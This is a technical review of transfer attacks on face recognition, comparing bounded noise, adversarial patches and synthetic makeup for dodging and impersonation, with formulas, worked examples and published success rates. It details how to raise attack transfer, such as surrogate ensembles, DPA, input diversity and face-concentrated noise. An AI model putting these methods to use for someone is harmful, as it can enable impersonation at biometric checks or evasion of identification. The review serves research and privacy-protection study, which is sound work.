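# Black-box transfer attacks on face recognition: noise, patches and makeup compared

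## How face recognition decides, and what the three attacks change

Face recognition automatically compares faces in images, either to verify a person's claimed identity or to find out who they are. Phones use it to unlock, payment services to approve purchases, and police to compare a photograph with a collection of known faces. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, and a small, deliberately computed change to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change using their own models and expects it to also mislead a model they cannot access. The change is usually faint noise over the whole image, a conspicuous patch on part of the face, or synthetic makeup.

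Some people want to fool face recognition so they can pass a face check as somebody else or walk past a camera unrecognized. Others alter their holiday photographs before posting them, so that a company that collects pictures from the web cannot link them to a name. The computation is much the same for both uses. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys the second use as part of a wider family of methods that hide identity in a picture while keeping the picture usable.

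### From photograph to decision

Suppose a face recognition system holds a woman's passport picture and is given a snapshot of her at a party. A detector finds the face in the snapshot and locates five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points fall as closely as possible on fixed positions in a template, and cuts out a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a recognition method still in wide use, worked with squares of 112 by 112 pixels. Its five-point template has since become the de facto standard, according to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026).

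The front-end steps (detection, alignment, cropping and resizing) affect both accuracy and attacks. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise in accuracy from 98.87 to 99.63 percent for FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, when alignment followed detection. In the 256-pixel photographs that Parlayıcı and colleagues used, the aligned crop took a region about 199 pixels wide and shrank it to 112, so the model received a resampled version of the attacker's changes.

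The square then goes into the recognition model, which turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (512 of them in ArcFace). The model compares faces by where their whole lists lie relative to each other, which training determines. No single number stands for the nose or the eyes. Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace to sort photographs by person. To make the task harder, they added a fixed angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between each photograph's embedding and the direction that represented its subject. The network could then score well only by placing the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together than plain sorting would require. After training, they discarded the sorting layer and kept the part that produces embeddings, so the model can compare people who never appeared in the training set.

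Deng and colleagues also scale every embedding to the same length, so that only its direction carries information. The similarity of two faces is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For embeddings *a* and *b* of length one,

cos θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂,

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, one version of the model placed photographs 28 degrees on average from the center of their own subject's bundle, while the nearest other person's center lay about 67 degrees from it. The gap is comfortable on average, but differences of age and pose push photographs of the same person apart, and then the two kinds of pair begin to overlap. (Some papers use the squared distance between embeddings instead. For embeddings of length one this is 2 − 2 cos θ, so it ranks pairs in exactly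 the same order.)

Because of the overlap, somebody has to choose a *similarity threshold*, the cosine above which the system declares a match. The usual method is to collect photographs of different people, compute the similarity of every pair, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the pairs, the *false-accept rate*, exceeds it. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. For a false-accept rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the value that about 1,250 of those pairs exceed. The threshold differs from model to model. Much of the attack literature reuses the four values 0.167, 0.241, 0.302 and 0.409 for the 1 percent rate, but whether they actually produce that rate depends on the front end.

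One percent is lax for real authentication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the same quantity the false match rate, and its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require one in 10,000 or better. They also recommend that the system wrongly reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine attempts. The false match requirement concerns "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face. The rate does not account for anyone who actively tries to pass as somebody else, which NIST gives as a reason for not relying on biometrics alone.

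So far the system has done *verification*, which compares one photograph with one reference to check whether they show the same person. *Identification* compares one photograph with everybody in a database. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, point out that admitting people by identification is more demanding, because each new face could falsely match any of the N people enrolled. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false-accept rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, a stranger would match somebody about 10 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent. At 1 percent per comparison, a false match would be almost certain. Police searches often work differently. The system returns a fixed number of the closest candidates, say 50, and a human reviews them. To evade that kind of search, an altered photograph has to keep its subject off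 the list, and the threshold matters little.

### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker can alter a photograph so that it no longer matches the person in it (*dodging*), or so that it matches a chosen other person, the *target identity* (*impersonation*). Privacy researchers usually call dodging "protection"; Kilany and Mahfouz call it "obfuscation".

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.30. The woman's snapshot and her passport picture have a similarity of 0.62, so the system matches them. Altering the snapshot lowers the similarity to 0.25, and she has dodged. A man's snapshot and a stranger's passport picture have a similarity of 0.05, so the system does not match them. Altering his snapshot raises the similarity to 0.34, and he passes as the stranger.

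Both alterations cross the same threshold, but they are different problems geometrically. Suppose an alteration rotates the photograph's embedding by an angle φ in an irrelevant direction, perpendicular to both the embedding itself and the reference picture's embedding. The new similarity is the old one multiplied by cos φ. The woman starts at 0.62, so a rotation of a little over 61 degrees brings her below 0.30, and she dodges recognition without the attacker having aimed in any particular direction. (Rotating directly away from her passport picture's embedding would take only about 21 degrees.) The man starts at 0.05, and a rotation in an irrelevant direction can only lower that. To reach 0.30 he needs a rotation of about 15 degrees, less than the woman needs, but it has to be towards that one stranger's embedding, and in a space of 512 dimensions nearly all directions lead elsewhere. An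 attacker who cannot observe the model under attack also cannot check whether the rotation is in the right direction.

Raising the threshold also makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. If the operator raises it from 0.30 to 0.35, the impersonation at 0.34 fails, but the dodge at 0.25 still works. A success rate therefore means little without the threshold the researchers used.

Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. The man's altered snapshot might have a similarity of 0.34 to the stranger and 0.50 to his own passport picture, so the system would match it to both. This matters because some privacy tools work by impersonation. In *DiffAM*, a makeup method for protecting photographs, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) steer each face towards a specified other identity and count the image as protected when it matches that identity. Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard for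 privacy, under which the altered picture should match neither its subject nor anyone else. A successful impersonation fails that standard because it shifts the problem to another person.

The *attack success rate* is the share of altered images that achieve the chosen goal at a stated threshold. For impersonation, the baseline is above zero, because a false-accept rate of 1 percent lets through about one in a hundred strangers' unaltered photographs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, unaltered photographs were accepted as the target 4.61 percent of the time on average, and 12.68 percent on the worst combination of model and dataset. An attack success rate of 20 percent on that combination would be a modest result.

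### What the attacker has access to

With full, or *white-box*, access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how changing any pixel would move the embedding. The attacker can then find a harmful change by ordinary optimization, repeatedly computing the most damaging direction and taking a small step in it.

An attacker without the parameters may still be able to send images to the system, observe the results, and use them to adjust the next attempt. Such attacks need many queries, and a system that authenticates people can refuse them. NIST's guidelines allow at most five consecutive failed attempts, or ten if the system also checks for fakes held up to the camera, before requiring a delay of at least 30 seconds. After 50 consecutive failures in total, or 100 with that check, the system must switch face recognition off and offer another method if one is available. A website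 that compares any two uploaded pictures may allow more attempts.

A transfer attacker has no access to the parameters or outputs of the *unseen model* they are attacking. They compute the alteration on *surrogate models*, which they have full access to, and submit the result to the unseen model without testing it there first. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, call this the "query-free black-box setting" and consider it the realistic one for a system already in service. The attack can work because models trained for the same task tend to react alike to some changes. "Black-box" sometimes also includes attacks by repeated query, and Kilany and Mahfouz add a "semi-white" category, in which the attacker needs full access to the victim model only while training an image generator. A makeup generator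 trained only on surrogates does not belong in that category.

In most experiments, the unseen model is a stand-in. Sun and colleagues, for example, use four public networks (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace). They compute the alteration on three and test it on the fourth, then rotate so that each network serves as the test model. They have access to all four, but don't use the test model until the test.

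### What each attack may change

Any of the three attacks can serve either goal. They differ in what the attacker may do to the picture.

*Bounded noise* may change every color value in a picture, but each only slightly. If xᵢ is one color value in the original and x′ᵢ is the same value after the attack, then the change must satisfy the ℓ∞ bound |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. Color values run from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is 16, or about 6 percent of the range. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the attacker may shift all 196,608 values by up to that amount.

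An *adversarial patch* reverses the bargain. The attacker draws a mask M, a grid with 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside, and builds the altered image as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where p is the content of the patch. Outside the mask every pixel stays as it was; inside, it may take any value. The region might have the shape of a spectacle frame or a sticker. Part of the appeal is that one can print a patch and wear it, which does not require getting an edited file into the system.

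*Adversarial makeup* has no such formula for its limit. A generator G takes the photograph x, and often a second picture y that shows the desired makeup, and returns x′ = G(x, y). The attacker adjusts the generator or its input until the result both looks made up and misleads the surrogates. The only limit is what the generator can produce. Adv-Makeup, one of the earlier methods, paints only eye shadow. Full-face generators have trouble leaving hair and background unchanged, a problem Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the methods before theirs.

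The three types of attack can overlap. Xiao and colleagues fill their patches with the output of a face generator, which makes the patches somewhat like makeup, and in one set of tests they also impose an ε limit inside the mask.

### Measuring how the picture looks

Four measures of image quality recur in the literature. The first three compare an altered photograph with its original.

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel difference on a logarithmic scale, in decibels; higher means closer.
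- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows; identical images score 1.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their internal features lie; lower means closer.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of such features across two whole sets of images, so it gives no score for a single photograph; lower means more alike.

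None of these measures tests whether a person would notice anything odd. Noise with ε = 16, for example, has a PSNR of at least 20 log₁₀(255/16), or about 24 decibels, even if it changes every value by the full 16. Sun and colleagues report 20.5 decibels for their own makeup, so by this measure the makeup alters the picture more than the noise ever could. Yet a viewer may well mind lipstick less than speckle across the whole face. The measures also give better scores to attacks that change less of the picture. Adv-Makeup has the best image-quality scores in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which they attribute to its adding only eye shadow.

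### The common account

Sun and colleagues also summarize how researchers commonly rank the three attacks. Noise can transfer, but its strength can't be guaranteed because of the bound on each pixel. Patches aren't held to that bound, so they are stronger, but they spoil the picture and transfer weakly. Makeup hides the alteration in something people expect to see on a face, so they call it "an ideal solution for balancing visual quality and transferability". They add that earlier makeup methods fell short on both counts, and they propose their own method to correct this.

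The account is plausible, but it comes from researchers presenting their own makeup method, and their experiments test only part of it. The table of success rates compares four noise methods with four makeup methods and includes no patches. The table of image quality covers only makeup methods, so the claim that noise looks worse rests on example pictures. "Strength" is also ambiguous, since it can mean success on the surrogates or success on an unseen model. An attack may do well on the surrogates but poorly on an unseen model, in which case loosening the bound on noise or enlarging a patch may not improve transfer. The account is best treated as three claims to test: that the bound is what limits noise, that patches transfer poorly because they are patches, and that makeup keeps its advantage when the other attacks get the same surrogates, the same threshold and an equally visible change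 to the face.

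## Why a perturbation computed on one model affects another

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the unseen model respond to pixel changes in partly similar ways. A short calculation shows that a small perturbation needs less similarity than one might expect.

### A small step on two models

Take impersonation. The surrogate gives the attacker's photograph some similarity to the target identity, and so does the unseen model. Each similarity has a *gradient*, a list with one number for every color value in the picture, which gives the rate at which the similarity rises as that value rises. Let gᵢ be the entries of the surrogate's gradient and hᵢ those of the unseen model's. If the attacker changes value i by a small amount δᵢ, the similarity on the unseen model changes by approximately

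δ₁h₁ + δ₂h₂ + … + δₙhₙ.

The attacker knows g but not h. Under the bound ε, the step that raises the surrogate's similarity fastest moves every value by the full ε, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative, so δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The two similarities then change by

- surrogate: ε · Σ |gᵢ|
- unseen model: ε · Σ sign(gᵢ) · hᵢ

On the surrogate every term helps. On the unseen model a term helps where gᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and hurts where they don't, and the step transfers if the helpful terms outweigh the harmful ones. (For dodging, the reference is a picture of the subject, and the attacker reverses every sign.)

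If every entry in both gradients has the same magnitude c, and the signs agree at 55 percent of the n values, the unseen model moves by ε · c · n · (0.55 − 0.45), or 10 percent as far as the surrogate. At 50 percent agreement, it doesn't move at all. In a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, noise with random signs would typically move the unseen model only about 0.5 percent as far as the surrogate moved, so using the surrogate's gradient is about twenty times as effective as guessing.

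*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the same relation for classifiers in general. If the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) instead of to each value, the ratio of the effect on the unseen model to the effect achievable with full access to it is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The absolute effect also grows with the size of the unseen model's gradient, which the attacker cannot influence.

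The experiments in that paper support both points, though on small models. The researchers trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits. When a surrogate's gradients aligned better with the victim's, the perturbations computed on the two models were more similar, and attacks lost less of their effect in transfer. Attacks computed on smoother surrogates, which were trained with a penalty on complexity, transferred better on average than those computed on complex ones. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which is far smaller than a face model. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) extends one of the findings to deep image classifiers, where altered images tended to transfer better if the victim's gradient at those images was larger, regardless of which attack produced them.

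### The budgets of noise and patches

The same sum describes a patch, except that it runs only over the values inside the mask. We can therefore compare how much each attack can change the picture. A color picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the noise changes every value by 16/255, and a patch covers a tenth of the values and changes each by 0.5.

| | Noise | Patch |
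|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 37,632 | 3,763 |
| Change per value | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| Total absolute change | about 2,361 | about 1,882 |
| Euclidean length | about 12.2 | about 30.7 |

In the equal-magnitude case, the effect of a small step depends on the total absolute change and on how often the signs agree. With equal agreement, the patch would have about 80 percent of the effect of the noise. To match the noise, it would have to cover 12.5 percent of the picture or sit where the unseen model's gradient is about a quarter larger than average. So a patch doesn't necessarily make a larger total change, even though no ε limits it. It does change each value it covers by eight times as much, and its Euclidean length is greater because squaring gives large changes more weight.

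The calculation is also unreliable for changes that large, because the linear approximation holds only for small changes, or for larger ones if the model responds almost linearly. Many neural networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the gradient depends on which units are active. Moving thousands of values by half their range switches many units on or off, which makes the gradient at the original photograph a poor guide to how the model responds to the altered one. The patch may be much more or much less effective as a result, and the formula can't be used to predict which.

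Noise reaches the same limit, but later. In the invented example of the woman's snapshot, dodging meant lowering a similarity of 0.62 to below 0.30, a fall of 0.32. If the similarity on the unseen model fell by only 10 percent as much as on the surrogate, the surrogate's similarity would have to fall by 3.2, but a cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and can't fall by more than 2. Attackers get around this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Each new gradient then has to match the unseen model's gradient at the new point, and the match tends to get worse.

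### Overfitting to the surrogate

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the gradients of surrogate and victim image classifiers over the course of an attack. After some initial steps, the gradients pointed in increasingly different directions. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop. The attack optimizes against the surrogate, so the surrogate's output soon becomes more wrong than the victim's. The next gradient is therefore based on a larger error than the victim's, and following it widens the gap further.

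One study tested the explanation by replacing either the pattern of active units or the output gradient in the surrogate's gradient calculation with the victim's. Either replacement improved transfer markedly. A real attacker couldn't do this, so the study also proposes a method that needs only the surrogate. It shrinks the perturbation's effect in a middle layer before computing the gradient, which keeps the surrogate's output less wrong and closer to the victim's. After 100 steps, this raised the success rate by 4 percentage points.

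An attack *overfits* when it uses details that matter to one model and to no other. A high success rate on the surrogate is therefore poor evidence of transfer. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed noise with ε = 16/255 on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and tested it on other networks. Ten small steps misled ResNet-50 on 99.6 percent of images, against 49.2 percent for one large step. The single step did better on the unseen networks, succeeding on 54.6 percent of images against VGG-16 and 32.8 percent against Inception-v3, compared with 36.5 and 17.7 percent for the ten-step attack.

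A perturbation should transfer better if it alters features that many models share. Two face models trained on different photographs must both respond to whatever distinguishes one person from another, perhaps the shape of the region around the eyes, but they need not respond alike to a particular speckle of pixels. A single surrogate's gradient mixes the two kinds of response, and the attacker can't tell from that gradient alone which is which.

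### Averaging over several surrogates

One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. With K surrogates f₁ to f_K and a reference picture t of the target identity, the attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that minimizes the *ensemble loss*

L(x′) = (1/K) · Σ [1 − cos(f_k(x′), f_k(t))],

the mean over the K surrogates of one minus the cosine similarity. For dodging, t is a picture of the subject and the attacker maximizes the loss instead.

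Averaging the surrogates' outputs or losses also averages their gradients, which preserves the component they share and partly cancels the rest. In an idealized case, each model's gradient has length one and consists of a component common to all models, which makes up a tenth of the squared length, plus a private component perpendicular to every other model's. The cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the unseen model's is then 0.10. It rises to about 0.18 with four surrogates and about 0.25 with sixteen, but cannot exceed 0.32 with any number, because the unseen model's gradient also has a private component.

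Measured gains can be larger than that. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the result on four vision transformers, a different family of architectures. Attacking the plain average of the surrogates misled the transformers on an average of 54 percent of images, against 23 percent for a comparable attack on ResNet-50 alone.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the surrogates as a sample from a population of models, much as training photographs are a sample from all photographs. It defines *transferability error* as the difference in expected loss, over the whole population, between the perturbation found and the best one possible within the same limit. This error is at most twice the largest difference between the average loss on the surrogates and the expected loss on the population.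 The paper derives from this a bound that is tighter when the surrogates are more numerous or less complex. A second result favors surrogates whose outputs on the altered image are both badly wrong and varied.

An attacker can't maximize both at once, because outputs that are all wrong in the same extreme way no longer vary. The theory also assumes that the surrogates resemble the population from which the unseen model comes. An unusual network that a company trains on its own private photographs may fall outside that population, in which case the bound would not apply.

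### Diverse Parameters Augmentation

Good face models are expensive to train, and an attacker may have only one. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), a two-stage method that turns one architecture into many surrogates.

The first stage produces the surrogates. Published face models usually lack the classification layer used in training, so Zhou and colleagues attach a new one with random parameters. They then train the network twice on a large face dataset, once from the published parameters and once from random ones, so the two runs are likely to arrive at different solutions to the same task. Each run lasts 35 passes through the data, and they save a copy of the network after the first pass, every five passes after that, and at the end. These copies and the published network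 make up the 17 surrogates.

The second stage computes the noise in 200 steps and clips it to the permitted range after each one. Its loss is the average squared distance between embeddings of length one, which is twice the ensemble loss above. From the second step onwards, the method also makes every surrogate harder to mislead by shifting the outputs of chosen layers slightly in the direction that increases the attacker's loss. The noise then has to work despite these shifts, which eliminates solutions that only just work on the unmodified network.

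The experiments test impersonation with ε = 10 on a 0–255 scale. Zhou and colleagues set a separate threshold for each unseen model at a false-accept rate of 0.1 percent, ten times stricter than the 1 percent common in this literature. Using MobileFace as the starting network and photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, they removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column averages the rates for four models trained to resist adversarial images.

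| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Resistant models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published MobileFace only | 5.3 | 73.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Published network and the last copy from each run | 20.3 | 86.7 | 33.6 | 17.8 |
| All saved copies | 35.9 | 91.3 | 67.9 | 32.9 |
| All saved copies, made harder to mislead | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 59.0 |

All four rows use the same bound. On IR152 the success rate rose from 5.3 to 67.7 percent without any color value changing by more than 10, so in this experiment the surrogates limited the noise's success far more than ε did. This is evidence against the first part of the common account, that noise is weak because of its bound.

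DPA gained little where transfer was already easy. On IRSE50 it reached 98.2 percent, against 97.3 for the best competing method, which randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step. That method reached only 18.4 percent on IR152 and 32.9 on FaceNet. DPA's success also depends on the starting network. According to the supplement to *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, DPA started from FaceNet succeeded on 42.6 percent of attempts against IR152 and 56.9 percent against MobileFace. This was well ahead of the best competitors, at 29.1 and 30.8 percent, but still far from reliable.

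It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from diversity. In the supplement, attacks using copies from both runs did better than those using only the run from published parameters, but adding the second run increases the number of surrogates as well as their variety. The success rate leveled off as training went on, which the researchers attributed to later copies resembling each other. This suggests that near-duplicates add little. The loss also includes a transformation of the input image, and the ablations don't isolate its effect.

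Most of the competing methods also used the published MobileFace as it was, while DPA trained for 70 passes in total and averaged over 17 networks at every step. LGV, the one competitor that also trained extra copies, reached only 19.6 percent on IRSE50, compared with 73.4 percent for the plain attack on the published network. Zhou and colleagues blame LGV's use of a single random copy per step and its lack of varied starting points. The method may also have been poorly suited to face models, or poorly tuned for them. The comparison does not include an ensemble of several published face models with different architectures, which an attacker could assemble without training anything.

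### Which explanations hold up

Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred attacks under common conditions, which makes their benchmark useful for judging general explanations of transfer. The benchmark covers image classifiers, and they discuss face recognition only in a short literature review, so applying their results to face recognition relies on analogy.

The evidence for overfitting is strong and comes from the benchmark, Li and colleagues' gradient measurements, and Zhou and colleagues' results on faces. Nearly every successful method in the benchmark can be read as a way to keep the attack from fitting the peculiarities of one model, whether by adding momentum, transforming the input or using more surrogates.

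It is less clear how best to combine several surrogates. Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that methods which adapt the weights or adjust the gradients outperform it, but their table only weakly supports this. Equal weighting scored 66.8 percent across all the tested models, while the four methods they cite as better scored 67.1, 66.2, 65.3 and 59.7. The highest score, 74.1 percent, came from a method that samples many versions of the surrogates. This fits the DPA result and suggests that improving the surrogates matters more than refining their weights.

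The evidence for shared intermediate features is also mixed. Among attacks that only need to cause some error, the best one with a specially designed objective suppresses features peculiar to the surrogate and emphasizes the rest. Its success rate averaged 71.6 percent, against 38.3 for the benchmark's default momentum attack. Among attacks that aim at one chosen wrong answer, which are closer to impersonation, only one of the three methods that work on intermediate features beat the two that work on the final output. It scored 37.7 percent, while the other two feature methods scored 13.3 and 11.6 and the output methods scored 14.8 and 14.5. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' statement that working on intermediate features "consistently outperforms" working on the final output.

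The most disputed explanation is *flatness*. An altered picture lies in a flat region if slightly different pictures mislead the surrogate about equally well. The unseen model's response is similar to the surrogate's but somewhat displaced, so a perturbation in a flat region should still work when one on a narrow peak would not. Benchmark results offer some support. The best gradient-based attack, Maximin Expected Flatness, searches for flat regions and averaged 77.5 percent, against 27.7 for the plain iterative attack. However, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced the attack, describes the theoretical basis for the link as underexplored.

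Later work has added conditions. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds that flatness helps once the difference between the surrogates and the unseen model is controlled, which an attacker without access to that model can't check. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) warns that a region can look flat and still leave the attack overfitted. It accepts the analogy behind much of this research, that a perturbation transfers to new models as a trained model generalizes to new data. But it says concrete evidence is still lacking for a connection with domain generalization, a trained model's ability to handle data of a different kind from its training data.

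Flatness may also be partly a side effect of removing a surrogate's peculiarities. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes adjusting a surrogate to agree more closely with a second, independently trained model. An ordinary attack on the adjusted surrogate ended up in flatter regions, although it wasn't designed to find them. If removing a surrogate's peculiarities also flattens its response, the overfitting explanation would predict success in flat regions too, and benchmark scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

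## Noise bounded at every pixel

Most noise attacks on face recognition are variations on the *momentum iterative fast gradient sign method* (MI-FGSM), which Dong, Liao and colleagues published in 2018. It is still the standard baseline, so claims that noise is weak are often based only on results for MI-FGSM at one ε.

### The momentum iterative method

The attacker starts from the original photograph x₀ and chooses a quantity J to increase, such as the ensemble loss for dodging or its negative for impersonation. The attacker then repeats three operations:

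1. Compute the gradient gₜ of J at the current picture xₜ.
2. Divide the gradient by ‖gₜ‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, and add the result to a running total: mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁.
3. Move every color value by a fixed step α in the direction given by the sign of the total, and clip the result: xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)).

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. μ controls how quickly older gradients lose influence. At μ = 1 all gradients count equally, and at μ = 0 the method becomes the ordinary iterative attack.

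This example uses two gray pixels with values 120 and 200, and sets μ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 16. Real attacks take more, smaller steps. The gradients below are invented and already divided by the sum of their absolute values.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 |
| First gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Running total | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Value after the first step | 130 | 190 |
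| Second gradient | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Running total | 1.55 | −0.05 |
| Second step before clipping | 140 | 180 |
| Value after clipping | 136 | 184 |

In the first step, both pixels move by 10 although A's gradient is three times as large, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. In the second step, B's gradient has turned positive, and the ordinary iterative attack would move B back to 200. B's running total is still slightly negative, so MI-FGSM lowers B again. Both pixels would then be 20 away from their original values, and clipping reduces that to 16.

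Some gradient-based dodging attacks have to start from a random perturbation because the gradient is zero at the unaltered photograph. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), which aims to disrupt face-swapping software, has such an objective. It minimizes the sum of cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(x + δ)) over several recognition networks fᵢ, where x is the unaltered photograph and δ is the noise. At δ = 0, each cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is zero.

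Momentum should reduce overfitting because a direction that persists over many steps is less likely to be a quirk of the surrogate at one point. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support in a table compiled largely from another paper's results. The attacks altered celebrity photographs to match other identities. Averaged over four recognition models, the success rate was 28.1 percent for a single gradient step, 45.5 percent for an iterative attack without momentum and 50.8 percent for MI-FGSM. The single step came last, although it had transferred better than ten plain steps in the image-classifier benchmark. Impersonation has to move the embedding in a particular direction, and one coarse step may not do that.

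### Input diversity and translation invariance

One of two common additions to the gradient computation is *input diversity* (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient is computed, though it usually has some chance of leaving the picture unchanged. Over many steps, this favors perturbations that still work after small changes in size and position, rather than those that depend on exact pixel alignment.

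*Translation invariance* (TI) is a method for making noise that still works when the picture is shifted slightly. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, but if a network responds to a shifted picture much as it does to the original, averaging those gradients is nearly the same as blurring a single one. The attacker therefore computes one gradient and replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbors. Adjacent pixels then tend to change in the same direction, so the noise becomes blotchy instead of speckled. Blurring removes the parts of the gradient that depend on exact position, which are also the parts least likely to appear in another network's gradient.

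Parlayıcı and colleagues compared the three attacks on faces, using 50 steps and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. They computed the noise on three of four models and tested dodging on the fourth, rotating which model was held out. The success rates below are percentages, first with the whole photograph resized as input and then with an aligned crop.

| Attack | Low-frequency share of the noise | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned crop |
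|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.8 | 60.2 | 38.3 |
| TI | 90.8 | 64.7 | 46.8 |
| DI | 49.2 | 75.1 | 64.3 |

Both additions helped, DI considerably more than TI. In the table compiled by Yahn and colleagues, however, combining DI, TI and momentum averaged 41.3 percent, below the 50.8 percent for MI-FGSM alone. Too much smoothing may be one reason. When Parlayıcı and colleagues computed MI-FGSM noise on a 128-pixel grid and enlarged it to 256 pixels, dodging success rose from 59.3 to 62.9 percent. With a 64-pixel grid, it fell to 42.9 percent. Moderate blurring removes details specific to the surrogates, but heavy blurring also removes details that would have affected the unseen model.

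### What ε controls

Raising ε strengthens the noise's effect on every model but doesn't make the models any more alike. Once the noise has driven the surrogate's similarity about as low as it will go, a larger ε helps mainly against models that respond less strongly. An attacker without access to the unseen model may therefore choose a much larger ε than the surrogate alone would require. In one of Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, raising ε from 8 to 32 increased MI-FGSM's dodging success on the unseen models from 3.2 percent to 96.3 percent.

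The drawback is visible grain. The worst-case PSNR is about 30 decibels at ε = 8, 24 at ε = 16 and 18 at ε = 32. MI-FGSM does slightly better than this because some pixel values change by less than ε. At ε = 16, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a PSNR of 26.2 decibels but an SSIM of only 0.641, which indicates that the noise considerably disturbed local patterns in the image.

Yahn and colleagues plotted the trade-off between SSIM and protection for their method, FaceCloak, which produces one noise mask for all of a person's photographs. They varied ε and tested masks computed on one model against five others. Even at an SSIM of 0.95, where the picture stays close to the original, the masks protected close to 70 percent of photographs.

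Raising the noise bound ε increased protection, but by very different amounts across models. Over eight increasing values of ε, FaceCloak's average success rate rose from 67.0 to 85.6 percent. On SENet, one of the six test models, it rose from 58.0 to 94.4 percent, but on MobileNet only from 71.8 to 73.6 percent. The remaining quarter of photographs on MobileNet presumably needed a different perturbation, perhaps from different surrogates.

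ε is also a poor measure of what people notice. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, surveyed viewers and found that neither the Euclidean length of the perturbation nor the other measures they tried tracked perceptibility linearly. One reason is that the same change shows more on a smooth cheek than in an eyebrow, as Yahn and colleagues point out, yet a uniform ε allows equal changes in both places.

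### Putting the noise where it counts

A uniform limit also lets the attacker put much of the noise in the background. On general image classifiers, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) measured how much of the noise fell in the tenth of the picture the model was most sensitive to. Standard attacks put about 11 percent of it there, barely more than chance. The paper's own method put 19 to 30 percent there while keeping the average change per value just under the same limit of 4.

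For faces, an obvious improvement is to put more noise on the face itself. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by giving one attack either a uniform ε of 16 or a limit that was highest at the center of the face and fell off towards the edges, with the same average of 16. Concentrating the noise raised dodging success from 60.1 to 92.9 percent on whole photographs and from 38.4 to 86.0 percent on aligned crops. The varying limit peaked at 32, so the bound was looser where it mattered most. Still, the attack came close to the success of MI-FGSM with ε = 32 everywhere, with half the average limit. Smoothing the noise by computing it on a 64-pixel grid lowered success on whole photographs by only about 1 point when the noise was concentrated, compared with 19 points when the limit was uniform.

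SSM-Attack (2026), by the same researchers, uses a neural network to control where the noise goes by predicting a separate limit for every pixel. The network is a state-space model, which scans its input as a sequence while keeping a running summary of the earlier parts. An iterative search then looks for a harmful perturbation within the predicted limits.

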